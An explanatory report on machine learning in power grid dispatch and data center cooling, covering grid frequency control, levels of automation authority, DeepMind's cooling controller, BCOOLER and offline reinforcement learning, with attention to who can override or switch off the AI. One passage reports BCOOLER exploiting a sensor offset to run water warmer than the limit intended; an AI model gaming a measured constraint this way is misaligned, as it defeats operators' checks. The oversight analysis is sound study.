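# AI in Power Grid Dispatch and Data Center Facility Control

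## How the grid is kept in balance and who controls it

For decades, automatic devices such as relays, governors and plant computers have done most of the second-by-second work of controlling power grids and data centers. Machine learning, which is software that learns from patterns in data instead of following rules written by an engineer, now does some of it too. Grid operators use it to forecast electricity demand and to advise the people who handle dispatch, the job of deciding minute by minute how much each power plant produces. Some data center companies let it run their cooling equipment directly.

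If software runs the grid and the data center, it matters who can still switch the power off. Grid engineers care because software fails and people then have to take over. It also matters for AI safety. Cutting the electricity is the crudest check available on a misaligned AI (an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend), and its effectiveness depends on how well people control the switches.

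### From the power plant to the server

Several organizations control the grid's equipment. At a power plant, the owner's staff run the generators and can stop them. Automatic devices make the fine adjustments. A governor opens or closes the steam or water valve to hold the generator's speed, and a voltage regulator holds its voltage. The grid operator, the organization that balances a region's transmission grid, tells the plant how much to produce. PJM does this for a large part of the eastern United States and ERCOT for most of Texas. The instruction arrives as a setpoint, a target value that the plant's controllers hold.

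Electricity leaves the power plant over high-voltage transmission lines. These meet at substations, where transformers change the voltage and circuit breakers connect or disconnect lines. Certified control room operators monitor the grid through an energy management system, software that collects measurements, estimates the grid's state and sends commands. Operators can switch equipment in or out of service from the control center, according to EPRI (2018), the electricity industry's research institute. A crew at the substation can open the same breakers by hand, and protection relays open them automatically on detecting a fault such as a short circuit.

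A large data center often gets its power through a dedicated substation, while a smaller one gets it through the local utility's distribution network. The utility controls the breaker up to the point of connection. Everything beyond that point belongs to the facility, including the main switchgear, the uninterruptible power supply (batteries that carry the load for some minutes), the backup generators, and the cabinets that feed the server racks. A building management system, the site's local control system, runs the pumps, fans, chillers and valves.

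What people can switch off depends on their place in this chain. Power plants on a shared grid feed a common pool, so shutting one down does not cut power to any particular data center. Only opening a breaker close to the site does that. When the utility opens it, the site's batteries and generators take over until they run out or someone at the facility stops them. A data center can also lose its grid connection unintentionally. *Centralized Protection Protection*, in the trade magazine PAC World, reports several cases in which faults on the transmission system needlessly triggered the protection of data center inverters, the power electronics between the grid supply and the servers.

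### Why supply must match demand

Transmission lines store almost no energy, so generators have to produce what customers draw at every instant. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Inertia and the Power Grid* that all the conventional generators in an interconnected grid spin in lockstep, and that their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz), in the United States. When a plant fails, customers keep drawing the same power, and the shortfall comes out of the kinetic energy of the machines still spinning. Those machines slow down, and the frequency drops. Engineers call the energy stored in the spinning machines the grid's inertia.

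How fast the frequency drops in the first moments follows from a short formula:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{lost power} \times \text{nominal frequency}}{2 \times \text{inertia constant} \times \text{system size}}$$

System size here is the combined rating of the generators online. The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which a generator could deliver its full rated power using only the energy of its rotation. Denholm and colleagues give a typical range of 2 to 7 seconds. Multiplying system size by the inertia constant gives the energy stored in the whole rotating system. The factor of 2 appears because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its energy loses only about 0.5% of its speed.

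Suppose a 60 GW grid running at 60 Hz, with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, suddenly loses 1.5 GW of generation, about the output of one very large nuclear reactor. Its frequency would start falling at 1.5 × 60 / (2 × 4 × 60), or about 0.19 Hz per second. In most of the United States, breakers start cutting off blocks of customers automatically and without warning at 59.5 Hz (59.3 Hz in Texas), to keep the whole grid from collapsing. If nothing else responded, the grid in this example would reach 59.5 Hz in about 2.7 seconds.

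Smaller grids have less time. In an example from Denholm and colleagues, a 30 GW system loses a 1 GW plant, and its frequency falls at 0.26 Hz per second, reaching the threshold in about 2 seconds. Customers' motors help because they have their own inertia and draw less power as they slow, but in this example they add only 0.4 seconds. Doubling the loss to 2 GW leaves about one second in all.

No control room operator can read an alarm, work out which plant has failed and order a replacement in that time. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, by Ben Kroposki of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, describes a flood of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. The governors stop the fall by sensing the drop in speed and opening their valves, with no action from the grid operator. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect through electronics and add no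 inertia by default, so frequency can fall faster on a grid with many of them and fewer conventional machines. The electronics can also respond many times faster than a steam valve. Both changes further reduce people's role in the fastest control loops.

Conversely, frequency rises if a very large customer suddenly stops drawing power, and generators in the western US grid begin to disconnect at about 60.5 Hz. Abruptly switching off a gigawatt-scale data center would therefore itself disturb the grid.

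### From milliseconds to a day ahead

Governors are one layer among several, each with its own tempo.

| Control | Typical time | What does the work | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Milliseconds | A device in the substation, using local measurements | Engineers choose the settings beforehand |
| Governor | Seconds | A controller at each power plant | Engineers choose the settings beforehand |
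| Automatic generation control | A new signal about every 4 seconds | The grid operator's energy management system | Control room operators supervise and make manual adjustments |
| Dispatch | About every five minutes | Optimization software that proposes output levels | Control room operators supervise and can change the result |
| Unit commitment | A day ahead | Optimization software that picks which plants to start | Staff have hours to review the plan |

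According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Automatic Control Systems* (2021), most modern relays need about 5 milliseconds to identify a fault, and some newer designs need 2. The breaker then takes a few cycles of the current to open. Both must act quickly because the current in a short circuit destroys equipment if it flows for long.

Governors stop a fall in frequency but do not bring it all the way back, so automatic generation control does the rest. The energy management system compares the actual frequency, and the actual flows to neighboring regions, with their targets. The difference is the area control error, and the software raises or lowers the output of selected plants to shrink it. About 100 balancing areas in North America do this continuously. *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1*, a rule of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires a design that gathers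 the data at least every six seconds. Plants take longer to change their output than the signals take to arrive, so the balancing takes minutes. The NERC definition reproduced in PS-Wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025) includes the dispatcher's manual adjustments in the same process.

The grid's fast controls mostly use data from only their own substation or generator. Controls that cover the whole region are, in the U.S. Department of Energy's words, "generally slow, open loop, and involve humans", where open loop means that the computer's output does not go directly to the equipment. The grid can therefore keep running for a time without its central computers, and a software crash at the control center does not by itself cut the power. If communications failed completely, plants would keep their last setpoints while governors shared out any change in load. The power would stay on at first,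 but frequency would be hard to manage and the risk would grow with time.

Remedial action schemes are an exception to the trade-off because they act both quickly and over a wide area. Engineers study a dangerous event in advance, decide on the response, and arm the scheme when conditions call for it. The best-known scheme protects the lines that carry power from the Pacific Northwest to California. If one of those lines trips under heavy southward flow, the scheme cuts hydroelectric output in the north and shuts off the California Aqueduct's water pumps in the south. It can also switch in a giant resistor near the northern plants, which absorbs 1,400 MW for about half a second and would overheat after three seconds. Nobody approves these actions as they happen, because people decided on them months or years earlier.

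### Four levels of authority

"Automated" covers too much, then. It describes the aqueduct scheme and also a program that prints suggestions on a screen. Aviation met this problem early, and the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, reproduces a ten-step scale that goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. It runs from a system that offers no help at all to one that acts with no human intervention. For grids and data centers four levels are enough:

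- A system *advises* when it offers one or more options and a person carries out whichever they choose.
- It *acts after approval* when it carries out a particular action once a person has said yes.
- It *acts unless vetoed* when it announces an action, waits for a set time, and goes ahead if no one objects.
- It *acts alone* when it carries out the action without asking, whether or not it informs anyone afterwards.

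A system is advisory if nothing physical changes until a person carries out its advice or approves its action. Closed-loop control systems change the equipment directly while people supervise, either acting unless someone vetoes the action or acting alone.

A system that acts alone may still have a human supervisor who can intervene. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes fully automated systems from "human-on-the-loop" ones, where a supervisor can interrupt the machine or take back control. Both act alone on the four-level scale, because the supervisor can intervene only after the system has started to act. How well the override works depends on someone noticing in time that it is needed.

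Each action an AI product takes has its own level of autonomy. Kroposki's slides sketch an AI assistant that asks the control room operator yes-or-no questions, such as whether to re-run a power flow simulation or redispatch the plants on automatic generation control. Both actions need the operator's approval, but only the redispatch could change anything on the grid. A later version might run simulations without asking but still wait for approval before adjusting a generator, so neither "autonomous" nor "human-controlled" would accurately describe the whole product.

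The FAA chapter also recommends that automation should only make suggestions where a task carries greater uncertainty and risk. Relays act alone, even though a wrong trip can black out a neighborhood. This can be defended on the grounds that there is little uncertainty. A short circuit has a recognizable signature, engineers have agreed on the response, and waiting for a person would be worse than the occasional mistake. This defense depends heavily on the relay following a rule that somebody wrote and tested.

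### Fixed automation and learned models

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) defines automation as the use of fixed rules and algorithms for predefined tasks, with deterministic outcomes and typically without AI. Most of the systems that run the grid fit this definition. A conventional relay compares a measurement with a setting, and a governor changes a generator's output in proportion to the change in frequency. An engineer can read the rule, predict its result for a given input, and test the cases that matter.

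Determinism is the weaker part of that definition, because many trained models also give the same output for the same input. It is more useful to ask where the rule came from. In a learned model, thousands or millions of numerical parameters come from training on data, and no engineer chose them one by one. People can measure how the model performs on cases like those in the data, but they have much less evidence of how it will perform when the grid enters a state the data did not contain, which is when control matters most. The Department of Energy makes a related demand that any future fast, wide-area controller act appropriately in conditions no one has met before.

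The label "AI" does not separate fixed automation from learned models either. Kroposki points out that the power industry has used AI for decades, including the expert systems of the 1980s, which used if-then rules to imitate a human specialist. Those were fixed automation by the test above. Dispatch software can combine the two. People write down the costs and limits, and a standard algorithm finds the cheapest solution, but the demand forecast it uses may come from a learned model. Cooling can also combine them, with a learned model choosing a water temperature and an ordinary controller holding it.

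Fixed automation already disconnects customers without a human decision at the time. Engineers can also update digital relay settings remotely, so anyone who can reach those settings can influence what the breaker does. Fixed automation is therefore not automatically safer than a learned model for someone who wants to keep control over switching, although a learned model adds a rule that no one can simply read.

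It matters whether a person wrote a system's rule and, separately, how much authority the system has. In grid control rooms, the documented learned models mostly advise operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that give its operators real-time insights and recommendations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), describes the use of AI decision support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy". GridOptions, one of the first such tools in service, shows operators a set of plans for relieving overloaded lines, and the operators choose one and carry it out. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would consider more advanced modes only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

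Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024) state on a slide in *Digital Twin + AI* that the "Final Decision Belongs to Operator, Not AI". This is a design principle from a research team at a national laboratory and a Texas utility, and it holds only as long as the people who build and buy these systems follow it. Some data center companies already let a learned model change the setpoints in their cooling plants directly.

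## DeepMind's cooling controller for Google's data centers

Google announced in August 2018 that a learned model was running the cooling at several of its data centers without anyone approving its individual decisions. The controller came from DeepMind, the London AI company Google had bought in 2014. It followed a version that only gave advice, and the people who had to carry out that advice were among those who pushed for automatic control.

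### What there is to control

Servers turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat. In a typical data center, air handling units blow cool air into the aisles between the racks, collect the hot air on the other side and pass it over coils of cold water. The warmed water goes to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a second loop of water, called condenser water. Pumps send the condenser water to cooling towers outdoors, where part of it evaporates and carries the heat away. When the weather is cold enough, some plants switch off the chillers' compressors and use outdoor air to cool the water instead.

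In most plants, rules in the building management system determine how many of these machines run and at what setpoints. Good rules are hard to write because the machines affect one another. If the towers cool the condenser water further, their fans use more power, but the chillers use less because they reject heat into colder water. The most efficient balance changes with the heat load, outdoor temperature, humidity and number of machines running. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) found that one plant's programmed rules handled this trade-off only coarsely, and that a learned controller often chose quite different water temperatures.

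### From advice to direct control

According to *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014), Google engineer Jim Gao began the work as a side project, in the time that Google lets employees spend outside their official jobs. He used neural networks to model how efficiently a data center runs. Neural networks are learned models that pass numbers through layers of adjustable weights. The measure of efficiency was power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity reached the computers.

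DeepMind researchers joined the data center team a couple of years later. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the system the team built from records that thousands of sensors had already collected. The team trained an ensemble, a group of neural networks whose predictions are combined, to predict average future PUE. Two other ensembles predicted the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour. These let the team simulate a recommendation and check that it would not push the data center past its operating limits.

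The system shown in the published graph of a day's testing was advisory, and operators vetted its recommendations and carried them out (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). The graph marks the periods when "ML Control" was on, a label that could be mistaken for direct control.

The operators learned from the software's recommendations, among other things, to spread the cooling load over more machines instead of fewer. But they told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. DeepMind responded by letting the software send its settings to the plant. In MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), Joe Kava, Google's vice president for data centers, said that managers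 trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about delegating more to an AI.

The system moved from advice to control because approving its recommendations had become a chore, not because of any finding that people made worse decisions. Any advisory system that gives frequent and mostly good advice, including one in a grid control room, will create the same pressure to let it act without approval.

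Direct control also produced settings that surprised the staff. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data center operator, said the system used winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," he said. During a tornado watch in the Midwest, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), the controller changed a plant's settings in a way that the operators found counterintuitive. On closer inspection, the change was right for saving energy in those conditions. Such successes make supervision harder, because an operator who has seen several odd settings turn out well has less reason to step in when the next one is a mistake.

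### The five-minute cycle

The controller runs in Google's cloud, away from the plant, and repeats the same sequence every five minutes:

1. It takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards combinations that would break a safety constraint, or in which it has low confidence, and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
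4. It sends the chosen actions to the data center, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints.
5. If they pass, the local system carries them out.

On the four-level scale of authority, this system is at the level where the AI acts alone. Gamble and Gao describe no pause in which an operator could object before a change takes effect. Operators supervise and can take over, but the system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day at each site, and the redesign was meant to spare people from checking them.

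### Eight safeguards

Google and DeepMind built eight safety mechanisms into the system. They differ a good deal in who or what does the stopping.

| Safeguard | How it works | Who or what can stop the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those with low confidence | The AI's own software, before it chooses |
| Two-layer verification | The cloud software checks the chosen actions against limits set by the operators, and the local system checks them against its own | Either layer can block an action |
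| Continuous monitoring | Software watches for violations of the safety constraints | The monitor, by detecting a violation |
| Automatic failover | After a violation, the plant goes to a neutral state | The control system, without waiting for a person |
| Smooth transfer | The handover avoids sudden changes in the equipment | Nobody; it makes stopping gentler |
| Constant communication | The cloud software and the plant stay in contact | Nobody directly; it can reveal a lost connection |
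| Backup rules | Conventional on-site rules stand ready to run the plant | Nobody; they take over after a stop |
| Human override | Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and their commands supersede the AI's | Any operator on duty |

The local check is the most important automatic safeguard because it does not rely on the neural networks being right. The confidence estimate lacks that independence, since it comes from the same models as the prediction. The local system uses ordinary automation to compare each requested setting with a limit before it reaches the machinery, and the site keeps this protection even if the cloud software fails completely.

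The controller's safety checks block only actions that violate a written constraint, so someone has to notice a bad action that satisfies every constraint. A magazine reported in 2018 that a manager can see the algorithm's confidence in the changes it proposes, which helps, although a model can be confident and wrong.

Google's operators can leave AI mode without shutting anything down because the on-site rules, which the industry used before, take over. This fallback makes the human override much easier to use than one that stops the cooling, since a false alarm only uses some extra electricity. But it depends on staff still knowing how to run the plant under those rules, a skill that can fade with disuse.

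Gamble and Gao also kept the controller within a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, giving up some savings for safety. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. People at the company set the range and can change it, and they have a financial reason to widen it. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local system rejected an action, the failover operated, or operators took over.

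### How a closely related controller makes its choices

Google's 2018 account only outlines the design. The details come from BCOOLER, a controller that Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google tested with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment and building management systems. Luo and colleagues describe its core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centers. They tested it at a chiller plant serving several university buildings and in a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER managed more equipment than Google's controller, including several chillers, and had to meet demand that changed with the number of people in the building. Its figures describe those two sites, not Google's data centers.

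Every five minutes BCOOLER takes in 50 measurements, which the team selected from 176 available ones. It then sets 12 quantities, such as the chilled water temperatures, the condenser water flow and the number of pumps. Two kinds of limits restrict it:

- 59 *action constraints* apply to the settings themselves. An example would be that a chiller's temperature setpoint must not exceed 42°F. The software can guarantee these because it never proposes a setting that breaks one.
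- 24 *observation constraints* apply to what the sensors will read afterwards, such as a water temperature that must stay at or below 45°F. Nobody can guarantee these in advance, so the software has to predict whether an action will break them.

The software first generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the action constraints. Ten neural networks then predict, for each combination, the plant's energy use and the 24 constrained readings over the next 15 minutes. The networks have the same structure but start from different random weights and see the training data in a different order, so their predictions differ. BCOOLER takes the average as its prediction and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the ten answers spread, as its uncertainty. For an upper limit, it keeps an action only if

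$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where μ is the average prediction, σ the standard deviation and u the limit. The factor α sets how cautious the test is, and the team used α = 1. A combination whose effects the networks disagree about therefore has to stay further from the limit.

Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F, and that only three combinations are left to consider. The numbers here are invented.

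| Candidate | Predicted highest temperature | Uncertainty | Sum | Predicted power plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: colder water | 42.8°F | 0.4°F | 43.2°F | 410 + 8 = 418 kW |
| B: slightly warmer water | 44.1°F | 0.5°F | 44.6°F | 385 + 10 = 395 kW |
| C: warmer water, slower pumps | 44.5°F | 0.9°F | 45.4°F | 360 + 25 = 385 kW |

Action C would use the least power, and its predicted temperature of 44.5°F is under the limit. Adding the uncertainty raises that to 45.4°F, which is over the limit, so the software rejects C. A and B both pass. BCOOLER normally picks the passing action with the lowest sum of predicted power and uncertainty, which here is B.

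In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, the controller explores instead. It picks at random among the actions that passed the temperature test, favoring those that look promising. This time uncertainty counts in an action's favor, because trying uncertain actions produces data that the networks lack. The temperature test still applies, so C remains excluded.

The margin measures how much the ten networks disagree, but networks trained on the same records can agree on a wrong answer. This is most likely in conditions that the records do not cover. Luo and colleagues claim only that the observation constraints hold if the prediction model is correct.

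#### Learning from the plant's own history

The team retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far. A snapshot every five minutes yielded only about 300 examples a day, and the facility managers expected BCOOLER to perform as well as the old rules within a few weeks.

The old records were also less useful than they looked because the programmed rules always reacted in the same way, so many recorded settings never changed. The networks could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone, and they learned to ignore the settings. Such a model scores well on the usual measures of accuracy but is useless for control, which requires predicting what happens when a setting changes.

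The engineers caught this by testing the networks against a few dozen relationships they trusted, such as the extra power that a second chiller uses at low load. They changed one setting at a time and checked whether the predictions moved the right way. They then restricted the inputs to each part of the model and, for some relationships, trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though the old records were about ten times larger.

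A separate Google team had the same problem on a server floor. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, compared a model trained on a week of ordinary operation with one trained on three hours of small, random changes to fans and valves, kept within safe limits. The three-hour model controlled temperatures more closely and at lower cost. Even a large set of records from normal operation contains little about what happens under other conditions.

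BCOOLER combines neural networks with rules written by engineers. The rules set the number of chillers running, because a chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the networks predict only 15 minutes ahead.

#### Writing down the limits

Facility managers can usually recognize an unacceptable situation when they see one, but listing every such situation in advance, in mathematical form, was new to them and hard. One limit on a water temperature depended on six other quantities through nested minimums and maximums. Some constraints contradicted each other, leaving no permitted action. In other cases the old rules led to actions that BCOOLER's constraints forbade, and the team worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

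The sensors also caused trouble. At one point a chiller's internal thermometer read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F on the main sensor. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements it discovered, which is correct if the main sensor was accurate. But because the limit applied to the sensor's reading, the same behavior would have let the water run warmer than intended, without any check detecting it, if the main sensor had been the faulty one.

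#### Switching it off

The old rules controlled each facility by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the plant accepted them only after an operator of the building management system flipped a switch to enable AI control. The system returned to the old rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or produced no action. DeepMind's team and Trane could each switch BCOOLER off by hand if they were uncomfortable with its actions. After a manual stop, Trane had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume control.

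Luo and colleagues do not mention the same requirement for automatic stops. Without it, the AI could stop because of a fault, recover and take control again before anyone had looked at the cause.

### Whether Google's system is reinforcement learning

The MIT Technology Review article describes Google's controller as using reinforcement learning and compares it to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat human champions at Go. Gamble and Gao do not use the term "reinforcement learning." They describe neural networks that predict the consequences of actions and software that picks the best permitted action. This description also fits predictive control, an older engineering method that uses a model of the plant to choose the best actions.

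*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) counts BCOOLER as reinforcement learning in commercial cooling but leaves out Google's data centers until a public primary source establishes that they used it. It also describes BCOOLER as building on earlier reinforcement learning at Google, so Rawat's use of the term is not entirely settled.

BCOOLER counts as reinforcement learning because it is rewarded for low energy use and learns from the results of its own actions. Those results enter the next day's training data, and the retrained networks change how it acts. Luo and colleagues call this a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between evaluating a way of acting and improving it. Some of BCOOLER's data come from experiments on the live plant, so it is not purely offline reinforcement learning.

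The BCOOLER team's statement that its core reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to Google's is good evidence that Google's 2018 system also used reinforcement learning, since it comes from the companies that built both. The statement doesn't establish whether Google's system also tried uncertain actions on purpose, which is what would matter to an operator. The comparison with AlphaGo is misleading because a program can play Go against itself as often as its developers like, while BCOOLER had to learn from real buildings because its team had no accurate simulator. The 2016 system, as Evans and Gao describe it, made predictions that people used to choose settings, so there is little reason to call it reinforcement learning.

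### What the savings figures measure

The three sets of results use different measures and different comparisons, so they do not form a trend.

| System | Result | What it measures | Compared with | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory system, 2016 (Evans and Gao) | 40% less | Energy used for cooling | Operation without the recommendations | One live Google data center |
| Direct control, 2018 (Gamble and Gao) | 12% better at launch, about 30% after nine months | Electricity used per unit of cooling | Historical performance before AI control | Several Google data centers |
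| BCOOLER, 2022 (Luo and colleagues) | 9% and 13% less | Energy used by the chiller plant | Trane's tuned rules on alternating days | A university plant and a mixed-use building |

The 40% cut applies only to cooling energy. Evans and Gao equate it to a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the part of the building's energy that does not reach the computers. A site with a PUE of 1.12, for example, uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, so a 15% cut saves 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6% of the site's electricity. The same percentage cut saves more at a less efficient site. Jonathan Koomey, an expert on data center energy use, put cooling at around 10% of a center's consumption in 2018, in which case a 40% cut would save 4% of the total. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) puts cooling's share at 30% to 40%, in which case the cut would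 save 12% to 16%.

Evans and Gao also describe the savings as "up to" 40% in one place and as a consistent 40% in another. They show one typical day of testing and don't say how long the whole trial lasted.

The 2018 figures are based on kilowatts per ton, the electricity needed for each ton of cooling, where a ton is a rate of heat removal of about 3.5 kW. Dividing by the amount of cooling corrects for changes in server load but not for weather. Google attributed the rise in savings from 12% to about 30% to the growing stock of training data, and its graph shows both rising between September 2017 and July 2018. But many other things change in a plant over nine months. When BCOOLER's savings also rose during its trial, Luo and colleagues offered three possible explanations: more data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for savings. They could not separate the effects of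 these factors, and Google's published data are not sufficient to do so either.

Another reason not to add the 2016 and 2018 results together is that Gamble and Gao compare direct control with performance "before AI control" without specifying whether operators were already following the advisory system's recommendations in that period. If they were, the 30% is in addition to the earlier savings; otherwise, it includes some of the same savings.

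BCOOLER's numbers are smaller and the most trustworthy of the three. BCOOLER and Trane's rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The team dropped the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's actions would not affect the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Both controllers met the observation constraints at about the same rate. Trane had tuned its rules before the test, which made them harder to beat than those of an average building. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days, most of the equipment has to run near full capacity, which leaves less to optimize.

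### What Google left unpublished

Evans and Gao promised a publication that would explain the 2016 method to other operators. Their post and the 2018 one omit most of what an outsider would need to check the results, including the names of the sites, their energy use in kilowatt-hours, and a list of the constraints. The 2018 graph shows more than 80 million training examples, but a site that records one example every five minutes would produce only about 105,000 a year. Google must have counted examples in some finer way, which Gamble and Gao do not explain.

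Some of the academic literature treats the 40% claim as an open dispute. Jadhav and Liu write that Lazic and colleagues criticized it in 2018 for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The paper by Lazic and colleagues contains no such criticism. Lazic and colleagues, who worked at Google, cite DeepMind's machine learning work as demonstrating that PUE can be improved, and present their own controller as complementary. The criticism is reasonable, since outsiders cannot reproduce a result from a company blog post, but it needs a different source.

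Jadhav and Liu also credit the Lazic team with a rigorously documented 17.9% cost reduction at Google. That number matches a drop from 142.2 to 116.7 in the score the controller was built to minimize, which combines penalties for fan power and water use. The financial saving was 6% when the new controller aimed for the same temperatures as the old ones, and 9.3% when it directly controlled the air in front of the servers. The comparison used about a day of the new system and a week of the old, and the old controllers were cheaper when the servers were less busy and the incoming water was cold. Lazic and colleagues ask for longer trials and claim only a potential saving of about 9% of server-floor cooling costs.

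Data Centre Magazine (2026) overstates the 2016 result by applying it to Google's whole global fleet and describing the 15% cut in overhead as a 15% improvement in overall PUE. That improvement would give any site with a PUE below about 1.18 a PUE of less than 1, which is impossible because a facility's total energy use includes that of its computers.

Meta, Phaidra and researchers at Tsinghua University have since worked on cooling controllers too, and buyers now have many savings percentages to compare. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that these figures are not always comparable and may tell operators little about what they could save at their own sites. It still calls Google's 40% the industry's best-known benchmark. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (September 2026) finds that evidence from deployed systems has not kept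 pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

Google reports a fleet-wide average PUE of 1.09 for 2025 and says its data centers use 83% less overhead energy than the industry average. Building design, equipment and climate all affect PUE, so readers cannot infer from the average how many sites the DeepMind controller now runs or how much it saves there. At a PUE of 1.09, cooling and all other overhead together use about 8% of the electricity, so any further savings from a cooling controller would have to be smaller than that.

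## Cooling controllers at other operators and the move to liquid cooling

BCOOLER learned partly by trying actions with uncertain outcomes in occupied buildings. Companies whose customers depend on their servers have good reason to refuse such experiments. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists unsafe exploration among the obstacles to using reinforcement learning in critical cooling plants. Researchers at Tsinghua University avoided such exploration by training a controller only on recorded data, and Meta trained one in a simulator.

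Both controllers later ran the cooling in working data centers, which is unusual. Of the 28 control studies in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, 18 used only simulation and 5 reached physical hardware or a production site.

### Learning from records

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes using this method to control the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China. The rooms host a large video-sharing website. Global Data Solutions, which employs four of the paper's authors, paid for part of the work.

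Each room has 10 or 11 of these units, which are air handlers fed with cold water. Normally, each unit has its own PID controller, a standard industrial device. It adjusts its output based on how far a reading is from its target, how much that error has accumulated over time and how fast it is changing. The controllers do not coordinate. In one room, several fans ran at almost the same speed for long periods while the server load went up and down.

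The learned controller manages all the cooling units in a room together. Every five minutes it receives a state of about 80 numbers describing the temperature and humidity around the racks and the condition of the cooling units. The state also includes the temperature of the arriving water and the power the servers draw, which the controller cannot change. It then sets a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit, so its action has 22 dimensions in a room with 11 units.

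The team trained it to earn as much as possible of this reward:

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1\sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2\sum_n \ln\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\right) - \beta_3\sum_m o_m - \beta_4\sum_m \ln\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right)$$

The first sum penalizes fan power, which grows with the cube of the fan speed *f*. The third penalizes opening the water valves (*o*), because that slightly increases the load on the chiller plant. The two logarithmic terms penalize heat, one using each temperature reading *T* in the cold aisles and the other using the temperature *L* of the air leaving each unit. The constant *r*₀ keeps the total positive, and the weights β bring the four penalties to a similar size.

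With temperatures in degrees Celsius, the penalty is 0.007 for a reading 5°C under its limit ρ, 0.7 for one at the limit, and 2.1 for one 2°C over. The penalty therefore discourages a hot aisle but does not rule it out, whereas BCOOLER discarded any action that it predicted would break a limit. On a small test rig, Zhan and colleagues multiplied the cold aisle penalty by 5 and by 10. The aisle stayed below its limit each time and energy use changed little, so the result does not seem to depend on the exact weight, at least over six-hour runs.

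A known problem in offline reinforcement learning is that a network can overrate an untried action and cannot correct the mistake by trying it. The records were also as narrow as BCOOLER's. One room supplied about 180,000 snapshots over 20 months, and the other supplied about 140,000 over 15 months.

Zhan and colleagues penalized the controller during training for deviating from the recorded actions. They also built some physics into the controller's underlying model, whose structure reflects which sensors sit near which cooling units. The model has to predict backwards in time as well as forwards, and training penalizes it when a step forward and a step back do not cancel out, which the team calls time-reversal symmetry. Heat flow is not really reversible, so I am inclined to treat this as a consistency check that keeps the model from fitting noise.

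 It helped in practice, since the controller saved less energy on the test rig without it.

The savings came from slower fans. By the cube law, a fan running 10% slower needs 0.9³ = 0.729 of the power, or about 27% less. It also moves about 10% less air, so the controller opened the water valves slightly further to cool the air more. Coordinating fan speeds also saves power. One fan at full speed and another at 80% together draw 1 + 0.512 = 1.512 times the power of a single fan at full speed. Two fans at 90% move the same amount of air but draw 1.458 times, about 4% less. PID controllers that each control one unit can't coordinate fan speeds to get this saving.

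The data center's managers let the team control four units per room at first, then six, then all of them. In the early tests, PID controllers still ran six or seven units in each room, which could have made up for a mistake. Zhan and colleagues report more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024, with energy savings of 14% to 21% and no violation of the 25°C cold aisle limit or any other constraint.

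Those percentages compare the cooling units' energy with the servers' energy and leave out the chillers, pumps and towers that supply the cold water. In one room the units' power fell from about 24 kW to about 20 kW while the servers drew about 550 kW, so the saving was less than 1% of the room's electricity. The chiller plant does not seem to have used more energy as a result, because the pump speed and water temperature held steady when the AI took control.

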